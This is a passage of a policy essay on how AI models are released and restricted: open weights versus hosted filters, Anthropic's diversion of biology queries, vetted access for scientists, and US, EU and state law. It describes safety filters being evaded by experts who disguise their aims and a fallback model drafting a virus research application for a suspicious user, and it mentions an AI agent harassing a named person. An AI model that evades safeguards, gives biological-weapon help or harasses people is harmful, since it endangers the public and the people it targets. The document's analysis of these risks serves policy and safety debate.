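The two camps disagree about who carries the burden of proof. Bommasani and colleagues want evidence of added risk before anyone restricts a model, while Özcan and colleagues want evidence of safety before anyone publishes one. With good evidence, they might often agree. But the best laboratory trial so far could not establish whether AI had halved or doubled a beginner's chance of success, so the side that carries the burden of proof will usually lose the argument.

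The burden of proof could sensibly depend on the model. Anyone who wants to restrict a small text model, or one clearly weaker than those already public, should have to show what the restriction would prevent. If a model is better at biology than any open one, its developer should have to show that publishing it is safe. The argument that open models provide no new knowledge has also weakened since 2023, because they now outscore experts on written virology tests.

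Tiers work only if most developers respect them. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can freely release a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. A tier system run by a few careful companies would still protect people from those companies' strongest models, but only until someone else published an equivalent.

### The US government's position

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with a section on encouraging open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. The Jerusalem Post reported that the plan called for developers to make these models freely available for anyone in the world to download and modify.

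The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order mentions neither biological weapons nor harassment, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. It also states that nothing in its section on releases authorises compulsory licensing. Ten days later the government used export controls to stop foreigners using Fable 5, which suggests that a voluntary review does not protect developers from compulsory restrictions.

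The administration has sent mixed signals on open models. In July an unnamed senior official told reporters that further action on China-related concerns was possible, according to Semafor. In August The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering bringing open models into the review. But Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) says the White House had excluded them from the testing, and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wanted American open models to become a top choice worldwide. Rumours of a clampdown prompted protest letters from AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, replied that the 2025 policy had not changed, according to MindStudio. The administration's security technology strategy, also from August, doesn't mention open weights, according to The Next Web's *White House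 tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026).

The stated policy in both years was therefore to support open models. Oddly, though, companies can have the government test hosted models before release but not open ones, even though a company can still correct a mistake in a model it hosts and can't take back published weights. Outsiders also know little about how the review works. The Daily Signal quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who thinks there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme operates.

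### Claude Fable 5, between the extremes

When Anthropic finished the model behind Fable 5, it could have limited the model to vetted partners, as it had with Claude Mythos Preview, or released it with the narrow filter used on earlier models. It no longer trusted that filter to stop well-resourced teams.

It chose instead to release the model to everyone and divert most biology and chemistry questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. It reasoned that building a more precise filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone else, including programmers and lawyers.

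The filter has what Anthropic calls a safety margin. It deliberately catches requests that are very probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, just as airport staff confiscate a bottle of water because they can't quickly tell it from something dangerous. With a wide margin, someone who finds a small gap in the filter will usually reach only harmless material.

In August Anthropic narrowed the margin by rewriting the rules that define what the classifier should catch, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier. Diversions fell by 85%, so a nurse whose questions had set it off 20 times a month might now set it off three times. Anthropic checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests, but did not publish how many of these requests the classifier missed, so users could not tell whether the model had become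 less safe.

Fable was still barred from answering questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Claude Opus 5 now answered them instead. Anthropic admitted that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It defended the restriction by pointing out that beneficial and harmful work can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine involves growing the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

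### Who pays for false alarms

An average interruption rate can hide a heavy burden on one group of users. Anthropic reported that the filters interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but that could be true even if they interrupted every biologist's every session, as long as biologists accounted for fewer than 5% of sessions.

Tests by Vals AI, which compares models, show that the filter mainly affects users who ask about science. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 answered 93.18% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly when Opus 4.8 could answer the questions the filter diverted, but only 55.56% when every diversion counted as a failure. Counting diversions as failures lowered the score on the company's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

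The higher science score also shows that diverting a question to the older model often makes the answer very little worse, because that model could answer most exam questions well. This is reassuring for students, but it also limits the protection, because the weaker model will give the same good answers to dishonest users unless its own safeguards intervene. Opus 5, which later took over the diverted questions, had drafted a complete virus research application for one of the suspicious users Anthropic described in September. The filter protects most on long and difficult work, where the gap between the models is wider, but it also hinders working scientists most there.

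Silicon Canals complained that a model marketed for scientific research handed the question of what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease) to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Drug research may have lost more. Anthropic's protein designers reported that Mythos 5 sped up parts of their work about tenfold. An outside laboratory without special access had to use an Opus model instead, and any patients who got a treatment later as a result won't know that a filter contributed to the delay. By November the loss in general science had become small. Fable 5.2, with its safeguards on, scored 74.6% on a test of scientific work by AI agents, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. For protein design, Anthropic published a score only for Mythos.

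A company that adjusts its filter in response to complaints will tend to loosen it too far. Biologists, who are paying customers, can complain every time the filter blocks a legitimate question, but nobody complains about a dangerous answer until someone has used it.

### Deciding which scientists to trust

Trusted access shifts part of the burden of restriction from scientists in general to those who fail the vetting. By late August Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists that it was setting up with the US government. Biologists and chemists outside the programme, including those in academic laboratories whose identity Anthropic had checked for a separate research plan, could then still use only its Opus models. By November life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

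A developer can remove some of a model's filters for certain users and leave the rest on. In June, Anthropic planned to give its first biologists the model with the biology and chemistry filters removed but the hacking filter still on. A virologist doesn't particularly need help with hacking, so the remaining filter hardly limits her work, and it reduces the damage if someone steals her password.

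OpenAI makes similar decisions for its own models. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work.

These criteria make sense, but they favour large and well-known institutions. A laboratory in Nigeria that tracks Lassa fever may do more to prevent an epidemic than a cosmetics company in New Jersey, yet the cosmetics company will probably find it easier to satisfy an American AI developer. Government involvement can also delay access for institutions abroad. When officials allowed Mythos 5 back on 26 June, a group of American organisations regained access before foreign partners did.

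Vetting is also a poor guide to intentions. The Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001 would have passed almost any check on his employer. Companies should therefore continue to monitor the scientists they approve, and give them only the access their projects require. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the decisions if the criteria were public and a rejected scientist could appeal to someone other than the company. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* proposes that regulators run the tiers, which would reduce the companies' power over science but increase the government's.

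### Comparing the forms of release

The entries below are judgements, since nobody has measured how well each form of release works against either kind of misuse.

| Form of release | Against harassment | Against biological attack | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Effective but impractical, since almost anyone may want a writing or image tool | Strong against outsiders, weak against an approved insider | People without a recognised institution |
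| Hosted with filters | Good for images if the developer enforces its rules, weaker for messages that look ordinary | Good against novices, weaker against experts who disguise their aims | Biologists, and users who need privacy |
| Staged release | Useful, because abuse tends to appear within weeks | Gives time for trials and better defences, but little warning of a secret plot | People waiting for the weights |
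| Open weights, filtered data | Weak, because others can soon restore what is missing | Some protection, but less if the model can search for information | Doctors and vaccine researchers |
| Full open weights | Only outside defences, such as platforms and the law | Only outside defences, such as DNA screening | Potential victims, who had no say |

A developer can combine several forms of release. For a general model as capable as Mythos 5.2, the evidence favours hosting with filters for the public and vetted access for scientists. Such a model could probably help an expert team develop a biological weapon. Its developer has also had to correct its filters more than once, which would not have been possible if it had published the weights.

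It is harder to decide whether to publish a model that is no better at biology than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Publishing it would add little risk by itself and would benefit researchers and small companies. The developer should still test a copy that it has retrained for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and compare the result with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest rival. If the result is unclear, hosting the model for a few months before publishing it has fairly small drawbacks. A delay is most useful when the developer uses it for something specific, such as a laboratory trial, or waits for a defence with a known date, such as the American DNA screening rules that take full effect in October 2027.

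### Different answers for images, text and biology

Many current models write, edit pictures and answer biology questions. The right restriction differs between these abilities because honest users lose different things.

A hosted image model should block requests to undress or sexualise real people. Few users have a good reason to ask for this, so the filter can block borderline requests too. It will stop some people who want such pictures of themselves, but they have other ways to make them. A developer who publishes an image model's weights can't enforce this rule, and people have shared variants on Civitai that make such images. Bommasani and colleagues add that image models take far less computing power to train than the largest language models, so a licensing scheme for expensive models would miss the ones that cause this harm.

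A wide margin would do more damage with text, because angry letters, crime novels and complaints to an employer all resemble harassment. Existing open models can already write insults in dozens of languages, so withholding a text model's weights solely because of harassment would prevent very little abuse. Limits on accounts and automated posting would probably help more, as would checks for one person repeatedly targeting another.

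In biology, AI systems can greatly benefit honest users, but there is a small chance that someone will use them to cause enormous harm. Restricting access by a wide margin would deny honest users much of that benefit, but a mistake could allow the harm, so it is worth vetting users.

A company can apply all these rules to a single model only while it hosts that model. It can't publish the weights for writing and keep back the weights for virology, because both abilities depend on the same numbers. It therefore has to base its decision about publishing the weights on the model's most dangerous ability, however harmless the others are. Alternatively, it can train a separate model for publication without the dangerous material, which works better for biology than for sexual images. The choice is easier for a specialised tool, such as a model that predicts how plant proteins fold, because the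 tool has fewer abilities to consider.

### What the law requires

No American law in force in December 2026 requires developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Pillsbury (2026) contrasts the voluntary federal approach with laws on the most advanced models in states such as California and New York. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the main duties under these two states' laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

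These laws cover help with biological weapons but barely address harassment. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, so separate cases of abuse would not count. New York's law similarly focuses on catastrophe.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act exempts smaller open models from some duties. The voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply covers biological weapons and harmful manipulation. Özcan and colleagues note that the code accepts that developers can't monitor open models after release, and encourages them to focus on safeguards before publication and on warning people who build on the model.

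The European rules partly cover harassment. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights, so a regulator could argue that it covers a model used to abuse women on a large scale. EU lawmakers addressed harassment more directly in 2026, when they agreed to ban "nudify" systems. Neither the definition nor the ban gives developers a clear test for whether a text model would make harassment too easy.

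Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress for stricter rules. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so the government, not the company, would decide whether the model's weights could be open. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas a bipartisan draft that Pillsbury described in June would have temporarily suspended some of them.

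The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This could cover some harassment, such as the agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh, but it would be less likely to help someone whose harasser gave the model explicit instructions. Such liability would also be hardest on developers of open models, as Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2023, because those developers could have to pay for harm caused by a model that a stranger had altered.
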